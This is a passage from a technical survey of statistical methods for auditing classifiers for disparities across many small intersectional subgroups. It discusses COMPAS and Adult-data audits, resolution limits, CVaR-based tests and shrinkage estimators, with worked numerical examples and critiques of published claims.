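The proof that this procedure works assumes a known reference rate and either non-overlapping groups or a yes-or-no outcome. Real audits usually have to estimate this rate. In 1,000 repeated audits of income predictions from US census survey data, Cherian and Candès found false discovery rates well below the 10% limit even when these assumptions failed.

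For an infinite collection of groups, one proposal is to split the data. The auditor fits a decision tree to one half to find a short list of groups with suspected gaps, then tests only those groups on the other half.

### The COMPAS audit

In 2023, Cherian and Candès applied their methods to ProPublica's data on 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. They audited 58 subgroups (48 according to another passage in the paper) defined by race, sex and age. They flagged subgroups with enough evidence that the false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. A false positive here is someone the tool rated high-risk who did not reoffend within two years.

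The audit traced the racial disparity ProPublica reported to younger Black defendants in particular. But it also flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, so age explains some of the disparity that a comparison by race alone would show.

COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, had argued for a different measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend. Cherian and Candès calculated with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. A high-risk rating therefore did not overstate the risk for Black defendants relative to white ones.

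Even by Northpointe's measure, positive predictive value, the tool performed worse for some groups. The audit flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for values more than 5 points below average. These findings are not independent, because each group contains the next. A low value among young white women could account for much of the shortfall among all women.

Cherian and Candès also calculated simultaneous 90% intervals for the difference between each Black subgroup and white defendants as a whole. They read the results as confirming Northpointe's claim of parity for several Black subgroups. That reading is generous, because an interval that contains zero would support parity only if the whole interval were close to zero.

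### Testing without resampling

The bootstrap is slow because it recalculates every group's gap hundreds of times. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a method that reweights the data once. To test whether a group's gap is zero, the method finds the most even weights on the people in the sample that make the weighted gap exactly zero. The more uneven those weights have to be, the stronger the evidence of a real gap.

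In the loan example, group C has 40 selected and 160 rejected members, and the overall selection rate is 0.41. To bring C's rate up from 0.20 to 0.41, each selected member needs 2.05 times the usual weight and each rejected member 0.74 times. If w is a person's weight relative to the usual one, the test statistic is −2 times the sum of ln(w):

$$-2\,\big[\,40\ln(2.05) + 160\ln(0.7375)\,\big] \approx 40.$$

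If the true gap were zero, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so C's gap is clearly significant. Group B, with a rate of 0.40, needs hardly any reweighting, and its statistic is 0.12. To test several groups at once, the auditor looks for one set of weights that removes every gap and compares the resulting statistic with a higher cutoff, such as 18.3 for ten groups. To find which groups have gaps, the auditor tests them one by one and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

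Tang and colleagues compared their empirical likelihood method with the bootstrap on simulated data, using each to build 95% confidence regions. With 8,000 records and ten groups, the empirical likelihood regions contained all the true values 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the bootstrap. With two groups, the figures were 95.0% and 89.9%. For ten groups and 4,000 records, the full set of simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap and 28 with empirical likelihood. A simplified version, which measures unevenness by squared differences and can be solved with a formula, took about two seconds but was less accurate in smaller samples.

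These results favour empirical likelihood, but it was compared with the unrescaled bootstrap, and no simulation had more than ten groups or any overlap between them. The method has not been tried on audits with hundreds of overlapping groups.

On the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that the positive predictive value was 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The direction matches the earlier audit, but the interval is too narrow because its calculation treats the rate for white defendants as known, when it is also an estimate. This matters little when the reference sample is far larger than the group's sample. Here, accounting for the error in the white defendants' rate would roughly double the interval's width and lower its bottom end to about zero.

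They also flagged groups at a margin of 1 point instead of 5. Black men under 25 had a higher positive predictive value than white defendants, while women under 25 and white defendants over 45 fell below the average. Women under 25 therefore stand out in both audits.

Tang and colleagues use the word "certificate" more loosely than Cherian and Candès do. They issue a certificate of fairness whenever the test finds no significant gap, so a certificate is easiest to get with very little data. Suppose a classifier selects half the population, and an audit finds that it selected 10 of 20 members of a group. The measured gap is zero, so the group passes. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.22 to 0.22, so the classifier might select only 30% of the group.

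### Tests that adapt to group size

Methods based on large-sample formulas can be badly wrong for tiny groups. The usual interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error depends on how much the decisions vary within the group. If a group has two members and the classifier rejects both, the decisions don't vary, so the formula treats the group's rate as known.

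*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* gives an example from the Adult income data. The test sample contained two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other". The large-sample interval for the gap between them and everyone else ran from −0.204 to −0.192, and the bootstrap produced the same result. Both intervals are too narrow, because two people can't determine a group's selection rate to within a percentage point.

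The 2025 paper therefore uses the large-sample formula only if there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every possible division of the population among those four categories as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with the observed counts. The auditor draws many possible populations from the updated probabilities, calculates the gap in each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. If zero lies outside this range, the auditor flags the group.

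For the two girls, this range ran from −0.190 to 0.488. It lies mostly above zero even though neither girl was selected, because with only two people the starting assumption outweighs the data. Its width still shows how little we can learn about the group from this sample.

The paper compared its size-adaptive test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the gap, using 20 random divisions of the COMPAS and Adult data into training and test sets. For one small COMPAS group, the measured gap exceeded 0.1 in about half the divisions, so whether the fixed limit flagged the group depended on the random division. The size-adaptive test never flagged that group. In Adult, it flagged a large group whose gap was below 0.1 but clearly not zero.

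In a group of 100,000 people, even a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant, though few people would call it discrimination. Whether to flag such a gap is a matter of judgement. The size-adaptive test checks only whether the gap differs from zero, whereas Cherian and Candès let the auditor set a margin that the gap must exceed. The size-adaptive test also checks one group at a time at the 5% level, so an auditor who runs it on many groups still needs to correct for multiple testing.

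### How small is too small to test?

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines a "resolution limit" as the smallest gap a test can detect in a group of a given size. For the tiniest groups, even the largest possible gap is below that limit.

The limit is easy to work out for a group whose members are all rejected. If the classifier rejects a share q of the population, the chance that it would reject all n members of a fairly treated group is qⁿ. With K groups and a Bonferroni correction, the auditor can flag the group only if

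$$q^n \le \frac{0.05}{K}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/K)}{\ln q}.$$

Suppose the classifier rejects half the population. Four rejections out of four happen by luck 6.25% of the time, and five out of five happen 3.1% of the time, so a group needs at least five members to meet a 5% cutoff. If the auditor tests 1,000 groups, the cutoff falls to 0.005%. Fourteen rejections out of fourteen would narrowly miss it, so a group needs at least 15 members.

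| Share of population rejected | Members needed, 1 group | 1,000 groups | 262,144 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 23 |
| 90% | 29 | 94 | 147 |
| 99% | 299 | 986 | 1,540 |

The size-adaptive paper gives a minimum group size of 35 instead of 29 when the classifier rejects 90% of people, because its test checks for gaps in both directions. The number of groups matters less than how selective the classifier is. A tool that picks one applicant in 100 could reject every member of a 200-person minority without giving an auditor statistically significant evidence of a gap.

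These minimums apply only when the classifier rejects every member of a group. For smaller gaps, the auditor needs many more people. Suppose the classifier selects 50% of the population and 40% of a group. To have an 80% chance of flagging the group (80% power), the auditor needs about 150 of its members if it is the only group tested and about 560 if it is one of 1,000.

An audit that does not flag a group has therefore not shown that the group is treated fairly. With 50 group members in the sample, even a single test would usually miss a true gap of 0.1. Only an interval for the gap can distinguish groups with small gaps from groups with too little data, so an audit report that lists only its flags omits important information.

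### Finer groups or stronger evidence?

Dividing people more finely can expose a hidden disparity, but it leaves fewer people in each group and requires more tests. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this is a moral problem as well as a statistical one. They calculate that a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities would have 2,592 intersectional groups. If the classifier rejects half the population, each group would need 16 members for the audit to detect, after a Bonferroni correction, that every member was rejected. That takes about 41,500 people, even if they are spread evenly across the groups.

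Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for a fairness metric in this situation:

- It should not hold a model to a lower standard for disadvantaged groups ("minimal justice").
- It should apply one idea of fairness consistently, without exceptions for a few people.
- It should not reward anyone for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong.

They argue that the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues allows larger gaps in smaller groups and can penalise data collection. Suppose a model is right for 85% of people overall but only 15% of a minority. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the size-weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the minority until it makes up 20%, the gap rises to 0.14, even though the model treats nobody worse.

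The point about minimal justice is hard to answer, but the data collection problem has a simple fix. Kearns and colleagues weight a group by its share of the population, not of the dataset. An auditor who knows that the minority is 1% of the population can use 1% as the weight, regardless of how many minority members the dataset contains.

Himmelreich and colleagues' own proposal gives up on equality between groups. It requires a model to work well enough for everyone, with the same minimum c for each group. If m is the accuracy measured among a group's n members, they calculate

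$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

An "optimist" presumes the model fair and accepts it at level c unless some group's upper limit is below c. A "pessimist" presumes it unfair and accepts it only if every group's lower limit is above c. Each then scores the model's fairness as the highest c they would accept.

The two scores can be far apart. On a German credit dataset, the optimist's score was 0.94 and the pessimist's was 0.12. A group of two young men brought the pessimist's score down. The accuracy figures also included people whose records were used to train the model, so even 0.12 may be too high.

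Both versions still have problems with small groups. The optimistic version applies the same threshold c to every group, but small groups can pass with much lower measured accuracy. A group of ten with a measured accuracy of 0.5 has an upper limit of 0.76, so it passes at c = 0.75, while a group of 1,000 with the same accuracy fails. Himmelreich and colleagues object to size weighting because it sets a similar lower standard for small groups. The pessimistic version protects small groups, but one tiny group can prevent any model from being approved.

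The formula also fails for very small groups, where it is needed most. If a group has one member and the model is right about that person, then m = 1 and the margin is zero, so even the pessimistic estimate is that the model is perfect for the whole group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* criticises the proposal for relying on large-sample results without offering an alternative for small groups.

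Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover multiple testing or overlapping groups in depth. This is a serious omission for the optimist, who rejects a model if any one group fails its test and will therefore reject many good models by chance. The pessimist needs no correction, and neither does an auditor certifying the max gap, because a false approval requires the worst-served group to pass its own test. That happens at most 5% of the time if the interval is reliable.

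They also concede that the optimist's score could discourage data collection, since more data might reveal a problem. To test this, they trained models in 2024 on growing portions of 18 datasets. The score tended to rise with more data, but the models were also improving. When the classifier is fixed, as in an audit, more data narrows the margin and tends to lower the optimist's score.

### Counting only the part of a gap that noise can't explain

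A test gives a yes-or-no answer, so it treats a barely significant gap and a huge one alike. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* replaces the verdict with a score. For each group, it takes a 95% interval from ℓ to u for the gap between the group and everyone else. The "significant excess" is the distance from zero to that interval:

$$\max(0,\ \ell,\ -u).$$

If the interval contains zero, the excess is zero. The overall score is the average over all groups. In the loan example, treating the 1,000 applicants as a random sample gives:

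| Group | Rate minus everyone else's | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.180 | 0.120 to 0.240 | 0.120 |
| B | −0.014 | −0.081 to 0.052 | 0 |
| C | −0.263 | −0.328 to −0.197 | 0.197 |

The average is 0.106. These intervals have no correction for multiple testing, so with many groups a fair classifier would tend to score slightly above zero.

The paper also presents a training method, SAFER, that penalises a model only for gaps that stand out from the noise. Ordinary fairness penalties push the model to shrink every measured gap, including those that exist only by chance in the training data. SAFER's penalty for each group is a smoothed version of

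$$\max\big(0,\ |\text{gap}| - 1.96 \times \text{standard error}\big).$$

Training could lower this penalty by increasing the standard error instead of reducing the gap. To prevent that, SAFER holds the standard error fixed while it calculates each adjustment to the model. It also adds a very small penalty on all gaps, because the main penalty becomes too weak to reduce gaps close to the threshold.

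The experiments measured gaps in true positive rates on five datasets. For each method, the table shows the lowest log loss among the settings that at least halved the average significant excess. Log loss measures how far predicted probabilities are from true outcomes, so lower is better. Predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.693.

| Dataset | Training records per subgroup | SAFER | Penalty on every gap |
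|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 20 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 71 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 16 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit | 53 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US public health coverage | 352 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did best on every dataset, but its lead on German credit is no larger than the sampling error. Ignoring gaps that could be noise only partly explains its results. SAFER also uses smoothed versions of the final decisions, while the rival penalty uses predicted probabilities, which can show no gap even when the decisions differ sharply. Removing the noise threshold made no difference on COMPAS, where most subgroup gaps were significant.

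The threshold mattered most on the German credit dataset, where, on average, fewer than one of the 31 subgroups had a significant gap in the test data. With a strong fairness penalty, SAFER kept its log loss at about 0.53. Without the threshold, the penalty also acted on gaps that may have been noise, and log loss rose to about 0.69, which is nearly as uninformative as predicting 50% for everyone.

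The experiments judged fairness by the same significant excess that SAFER is designed to reduce, so they don't show whether it reduces real gaps that are too small or too uncertain to count toward that excess. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can remain below the threshold, so SAFER does almost nothing to correct it. The score also falls when there is less data. If the loan sample had only 100 applicants with the same selection rates, the average excess would fall from 0.106 to about 0.02 using large-sample intervals. Group A's excess would be zero and group C's would be 0.06, although the lender would be treating both groups as before.

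## What is gained by averaging over the worst-treated groups?

The max gap takes so much data to test because it can depend on a single small group. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose averaging over several of the worst-treated groups instead, using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. A bank's CVaR at the 95% level is its average loss over the worst 5% of possible outcomes. An audit based on CVaR can need far fewer people than any test of the max gap, but it can miss one badly treated group among many.

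*Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) introduced CVaR to the fairness literature as a training objective. It split a model's loss into one loss per subgroup and trained the model to reduce the CVaR of those losses. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) describes this quantity as the worst average loss for subgroups of a given size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use CVaR to audit a fixed classifier.

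### The definition

Each group g has a gap Δ(g) and a weight w_g, and the weights add up to 1. The auditor chooses a number α between 0 and 1, then looks for the set Q of groups with the largest weighted sum of gaps among all sets whose total weight is at most 1 − α. The metric is

$$F_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ \max_{Q:\ \sum_{g \in Q} w_g \le 1-\alpha}\ \sum_{g \in Q} w_g\,\Delta(g).$$

With 1,000 equally weighted groups and α = 0.9, this is the average gap of the 100 groups with the largest gaps.

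An average can't exceed its largest member, so F_α never exceeds the max gap. The two are equal when 1 − α is the weight of the group with the largest gap, because Q then contains only that group. For |𝒢| equally weighted groups, this happens at α = 1 − 1/|𝒢|.

Since Q can only contain whole groups, the metric can miss gaps in groups that are too large to fit. In the loan example, groups A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gaps of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.21. At α = 0.9, no group fits into the remaining 10%, so the metric is zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this in their theorems by assuming that no group's weight exceeds 1 − α.

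The usual form of CVaR can also count part of a group. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), which studies models judged by their subgroup risks, writes CVaR as a reweighting. In the notation used here, CVaR is the highest weighted average possible when no group's weight exceeds w_g/(1 − α). At α = 0.5, each group's weight can at most double, so C gets 0.4 and A gets the remaining 0.6.

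| α | Whole groups only | Parts of groups allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.138 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.21 |

With thousands of small groups, the two versions nearly agree.

If F_α is at least 0.1, the max gap must be too, but the reverse doesn't hold. When F_α is below 0.1 and α = 0.9, a group with weight w can still have a gap of almost 0.01/w. For a single group whose weight is its population share, this is as lenient as a size-weighted limit of γ = 0.01. But CVaR adds up the gaps of many small groups. If 100 groups with a weight of 0.1% each have a gap of 0.2, F_α is at least 0.2, even though each group's size-weighted gap is 0.0002.

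### Testing with pairs of people

Estimating F_α directly could still take a lot of data, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues test only whether it is zero or at least ε. Their test uses the weighted variance of the group rates. If r_g is the rate of group g and r̄ is the weighted mean, the variance is

$$V = \sum_g w_g (r_g - \bar r)^2 = \sum_g w_g r_g^2 - \bar r^2.$$

This variance is at least (1 − α)F_α². To see why, suppose the groups in Q have a total weight of exactly 1 − α. Their average gap is F_α, so their average squared gap is at least F_α², and they contribute at least (1 − α)F_α² to V. The other groups can only add to that. The general proof uses Cauchy–Schwarz and also covers sets with a smaller total weight.

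If F_α is zero, all groups have the same rate and V is zero. If F_α is at least ε, V is at least (1 − α)ε². With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, V is zero in the first case and at least 0.001 in the second, and the test's threshold is halfway between them, at 0.0005.

To estimate V, the auditor needs r_g² for each group. Squaring the sample rate gives a number that is too high on average. With one sampled member, for example, the sample rate is 0 or 1, and squaring it changes nothing, so the result averages r_g instead of r_g². Two members solve the problem, because the chance that the classifier selects both is exactly r_g². If a sample contains M members of a group and the classifier selects S of them, the test uses the share of pairs in which it selects both:

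$$\frac{S(S-1)}{M(M-1)}.$$

For three selected members out of five, this is 0.3, while the squared sample rate is 0.36.

A group with fewer than two sampled members contributes zero. To compensate, the test divides each group's term by the probability that the sample contains at least two members of that group. The weighted sum is then an unbiased estimate of Σ w_g r_g². The test estimates r̄ in a similar way and subtracts the square of that estimate. Squaring the estimate adds a small bias, which a version using pairs from different groups would avoid.

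### Why the square root of the number of groups is enough

The saving arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. A sample of n people contains about n²/2 pairs. With |𝒢| equally sized groups, about one pair in |𝒢| comes from the same group, so about n²/(2|𝒢|) pairs are useful. With 1,024 groups, an auditor can expect one such pair from only 46 people.

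The number of pairs the test needs depends on α and ε, but not on the number of groups. Collecting N pairs takes about √(2N|𝒢|) people, so four times as many groups require only twice as many people. For equal weights, the proof of Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a sufficient sample size of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal{G}|}}{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\varepsilon^4}.$$

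They also prove that no test using a simple random sample can improve on the square root when α and ε are fixed. Their proof moves the rates of some groups up or down at random. One member of such a group provides no information because both directions are equally likely, but two members do because the same shift applies to both.

A rough calculation shows how much data this saves. Suppose the overall selection rate is 0.5, α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Two members of the same group receive the same decision 50% of the time if all groups have equal selection rates, and 50.2% of the time if V = 0.001. Distinguishing these two probabilities with a 5% error takes about 680,000 pairs, by a normal approximation. With 262,144 groups, a sample of about 600,000 people contains that many same-group pairs, whereas a test of the max gap needs at least 89 million people.

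Unequal weights can reduce the sample further if the auditor controls how often each group enters it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend sampling groups in proportion to w_g^(2/3), which includes small groups more often than their weights alone would. The first term of the sample size then depends on an effective number of groups,

$$\Big(\sum_g w_g^{2/3}\Big)^3,$$

whose logarithm is known as the Rényi entropy of order 2/3. If 5% of people have each of ten independent attributes and the weights are population shares, the effective number is about 18 instead of 1,024.

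### A cost that doesn't depend on the number of groups

An auditor who can recruit people by group can choose pairs from the same group instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. In what Monteiro Paes and colleagues call attribute specific sampling, the auditor picks each group with probability nw_g/2 and takes two people from each group picked. The expected sample is n people, or n/2 pairs, however many groups there are. For fixed α and ε, the required sample is of order 1/((1 − α)²ε⁴).

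This plan requires every group to have a small weight. The probability nw_g/2 can't exceed 1, so no weight can exceed 2/n, and the theorem assumes that the largest weight is at most a small constant times ε⁴. In the calculation above, 680,000 pairs would require about 1.4 million people and at least 680,000 groups. With only 262,144 groups, simple random sampling is the better choice.

The auditor must also be able to find two members of any group that comes up. For a group that contains one person in 9.8 million, as in the earlier example with ten attributes, the auditor would have to search through about 20 million people. The number in the theorem includes only the people whose decisions the auditor checks, not those screened to find them. The plan is therefore most useful when a register already lists everyone's attributes.

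### The simulations

In 2023, Monteiro Paes and colleagues simulated ten yes-or-no attributes, which give 1,024 groups. The classifier selected 5% of people in a randomly chosen fifth of the groups and 50% of everyone else. They compared their test with a plug-in test of the max gap, and varied the share of people with each attribute to make the group weights more or less equal.

With 512 samples and equal groups, sampling two people from each chosen group worked best. The CVaR test on a simple random sample did about as well as the max-gap test. When only 5% of people had each attribute, sampling in proportion to w_g^(2/3) kept the false alarm rate below 10% as long as the auditor accepted missing more than 20% of real disparities. But here the group with none of the attributes has 60% of the weight, so the theorem applies only if α is at most 0.40.

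Another comparison measured the area under the curve of false alarms against misses, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The max-gap test stayed above 0.3 with up to 1,500 samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that the CVaR test fell below 0.2 with 300 samples under every sampling plan. This claim is hard to reconcile with their finding that, for equal groups, the CVaR test with simple random sampling did no better than the max-gap test.

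They also report almost perfect results for equal groups from just 100 people under attribute-specific sampling, which is surprising too. If those people form 50 pairs, the classifier would select both members of about 10 pairs, compared with 8.4 if every group had the average rate of 0.41. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

The simulated disparity was large and widespread. With equal groups, V is about 0.032, more than 30 times the smallest value that a test with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 has to detect. The simulations therefore show little about subtle disparities and nothing about a single mistreated group.

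### Can 50,000 people cover 39 million groups?

With 50,000 samples, ε = 0.1 and an error of at most 45%, Monteiro Paes and colleagues put the limit for the max gap at 2^17.6 groups (about 200,000). For CVaR at α = 0.9, they put it at 2^25.2 (about 39 million). They conclude that an auditor could reliably test a model with 25 yes-or-no attributes for CVaR fairness.

This doesn't follow. Like the limit for the max gap, 2^25.2 comes from a lower bound on the error, so it is only a ceiling, and a test may fail below it too. The number also doesn't match the published formula, which requires

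$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\exp\!\left(\frac{1024\,(1-\alpha)\,n^2\varepsilon^4}{\alpha^4\,|\mathcal{G}|}\right) - 1}\ \ge\ 0.1$$

and gives a ceiling of about 2^29.9.

With 39 million groups of equal size, 50,000 people form only about 32 pairs from the same group, which is far too few to tell whether the rate of agreement is 50% or 50.2%. The paper's upper limit on the test's probability of error is also uninformative at this size, because it is over 5 million and a probability never exceeds 1.

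As with the max gap, choosing the unusual groups at random gives a better ceiling. The published proof fixes in advance which tenth of the groups they come from. With a random tenth and tighter constants, the condition becomes approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\exp\!\left(\frac{8\,(1-\alpha)^2 n^2\varepsilon^4}{\alpha^4\,|\mathcal{G}|}\right) - 1}\ \ge\ 0.1,$$

which allows at most about 780,000 groups. Twenty attributes are already too many. The corresponding ceiling for the max gap was about 620 groups, so CVaR still has a large advantage, but 25 attributes are out of reach with 50,000 people.

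### One mistreated group among 1,024

Suppose there are 1,024 groups of equal size. One has a gap of 0.4, and the others all have the same rate. At α = 0.9, F_α averages over the roughly 102 worst-treated groups. All but one of these have gaps close to zero, so F_α is about 0.004. About 25 groups would need gaps of 0.4 for F_α to reach 0.1.

With ε = 0.1, the test would return zero even if the auditor knew every rate exactly, because the variance V is about 0.00016, well below the test's threshold of 0.0005.

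Lowering the threshold means the CVaR test needs a larger sample. Even with a threshold chosen for this particular case, detecting the group with a 5% error would take about 240,000 people. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 136,000 people are enough to estimate all 1,024 rates to within 0.2. Those estimates would reveal the gap and also show which group is affected, which the CVaR test can't show.

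Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their metric could overlook "uniquely rare and unsampled groups". They say this should be rare in practice but offer no evidence of how rare, and they call for studies on real data. They add that the auditor can tune α, and they recommend the largest value that the available data can support.

Setting α = 1 − 1/1,024 makes the metric equal to the max gap, so it would detect the mistreated group, but the saving in data is lost. The first term of the sample size then grows as |𝒢|^(3/2), faster than the |𝒢| log |𝒢| needed to check every group separately. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the CVaR test needs less data than separate checks only if the average covers more than about √|𝒢| groups, which is 32 out of 1,024.

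The auditor can also give more weight to particular groups. At α = 0.9, the metric reflects the full gap of a group with a weight of 0.1, however few people belong to it. This protects only groups that the auditor already worries about.

### Later uses and criticism

Recent work has used CVaR mostly to train or compare models, not to reduce the size of an audit. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) applies a wider family of risk measures, which includes CVaR, to classifiers with more than two possible outcomes.

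Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, compare how stable a model's explanations are across intersectional groups. They make small changes to a person's data and measure how much the explanation of the model's decision changes. They then average the differences between pairs of groups, counting only pairs that include a group with especially unstable explanations. A pair's weight grows with its distance past the cut-off, so pairs just beyond it barely count, whereas ordinary CVaR gives every group in the tail its original weight. The steeper weighting makes a single extreme group harder to overlook, but it also brings back some of the maximum's dependence on a few noisy estimates.

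In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) object that CVaR gives no guarantee about cases more extreme than those already observed. They study individuals, measuring how much a model's score changes when a person's recorded race or other protected attribute is altered. They model the largest score changes with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used to predict rare events such as record temperatures.

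In one example, a standard fairness method was applied to a neural network trained on the Adult income data. The method reduced an average measure of racial disparity from 0.05 to 0.02, but the largest disadvantage expected in 1,000 queries rose from 0.42 to 0.80 for Black people and from 0.14 to 0.93 for white people. Improving an average can therefore make the worst cases much worse. Extreme value theory is harder to apply to gaps between groups, because it needs many reliably measured extreme values that follow a common pattern, and a single group that a classifier treats differently may not fit any pattern.

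*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* averages over all groups, which dilutes a lone group's gap about ten times as much as CVaR does at α = 0.9. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* uses the maximum gap, so it does not dilute a lone group's gap at all.

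## Can data from larger groups help to estimate small ones?

An auditor who wants a rate for every subgroup, however small, can estimate it partly from larger groups with some of the same attributes. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. Suppose a sample contains 10 Black women and 500 people from each of the other three groups, and the true selection rates are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
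| White | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Black | 0.45 | 0.35 |

A rate measured on 10 Black women has a typical error of 0.15. But women's rate is 0.10 below men's in both races, so the auditor can also estimate it from the other groups:

$$r_{\text{Black women}} = r_{\text{Black men}} + r_{\text{white women}} - r_{\text{white men}} = 0.45 + 0.50 - 0.60 = 0.35.$$

This estimate has a typical error of about 0.04, the same as if the auditor had sampled about 150 Black women. It works because the effects of race and sex add together. An interaction is a departure from that pattern that exists only at the intersection of race and sex. When a classifier accepts only Black men and white women, the differences in acceptance rates come entirely from interaction. The formula then gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, an acceptance rate of 200% for Black women, whom the classifier always rejects.

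Most methods therefore combine a prediction from other groups with the group's own rate. Popoola and Sheppard do this for the stability scores of a model's explanations. Written for a rate r̂ measured on n people and an overall mean r̄, their formula is

$$\tilde r = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\hat r + \frac{k}{n+k}\,\bar r.$$

With k = 20, the estimate for a group of 20 people lies halfway between the group's own rate and the mean, while the estimate for a group of 2,000 stays close to the group's own rate. Pulling estimates towards a simpler pattern, here the mean, is called shrinkage. It adds bias but reduces noise, and usually lowers the total error. Empirical Bayes methods estimate k from the data as the variance of individual outcomes divided by the variance of the groups' true rates.

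### Structured regression

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) shrink subgroup estimates towards a pattern built from single attributes. One of their samples has 5,000 diabetes patients, including 620 women over 80, only six of whom are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex have fewer than 25 patients.

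The method models the true rate of combination a as

$$\mu_a = \theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi^a,$$

where φᵃ lists the combination's features. These include an indicator for each attribute value, such as "Hispanic", and one for each full combination. The auditor can add explanatory features, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. If Zₐ is the measured rate and nₐ the group's size, the method chooses the coefficients that minimise

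$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}\big(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi^a - Z_a\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

The first part keeps the estimates close to the measured rates, especially in large groups. It uses one noise level σ² for all groups, because small groups have too few people to estimate their own reliably. The second part, the lasso penalty, shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. With λ = 0, the method returns the measured rates, and with a very large λ it gives every group the same rate. Cross-validation picks the value in between whose estimates best predict data left out of the fit.

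The penalty is smaller when one coefficient captures a pattern that many groups share. If the rate is 0.1 lower in all 16 female combinations, one coefficient for "female" adds 0.1λ to the total, while 16 separate coefficients add 1.6λ. A combination gets its own coefficient only if that coefficient improves the fit to the data by more than it adds to the penalty.

Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow, because the lasso's estimates are biased by design. To compute intervals, Herlihy and colleagues use the lasso to select features, refit the model with a penalty only on the features the lasso did not select, and repeat the process on resampled residuals.

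### Accuracy on medical and speech data

In their main experiment in 2024, Herlihy and colleagues trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it. Structured regression was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately across six measures, including selection rates and false negative rates. The gains were largest in groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler shrinkage methods, empirical Bayes and James–Stein, were nearly as accurate as structured regression.

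The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. However, that rate is an average over all 32 groups. If the intervals for one group never contained the true value, the average would fall by only about three percentage points.

The second dataset had 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers, transcribed by five commercial speech recognition systems. Black men had the highest word error rate and white women the lowest. Structured regression moved both groups' estimates towards the mean, which reduces the largest gap.

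*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) refined this approach. It estimates separately how much rates vary by each attribute and combination of attributes, and it sets the amount of shrinkage without holding out data. It was more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes data and on a language model's income predictions. It can also use information from other organisations that use the same model. In a test on 50 US states and territories, this roughly halved the typical error when only a tenth of the data was available, though the estimates got worse in two of them. The comparison left out groups with fewer than 40 records in the full data, so it does not cover the smallest groups.

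*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) applies the same idea to school tests and lets the data determine how much each state or country borrows from the others, instead of fixing the amount in advance.

### Can a test detect an interaction?

Herlihy and colleagues also use goodness-of-fit tests to check whether disparities are additive across attributes. An F-test shows whether adding interactions to a model that has only single attributes reduces the squared error by more than chance would.

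In the speech data, the interaction between race and gender was significant (p < 0.001) when they treated every recording as independent, but not when they used one average per speaker to avoid counting the same person many times. They conclude that the data support additive disparities but can't rule out an interaction.

They also tested the method on semi-synthetic data, which combine real patient records with invented outcomes, so that the right answer is known.

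| What determined the outcome | p-value for an interaction of age and race |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.576 |
| Age and race, added together | 0.089 |
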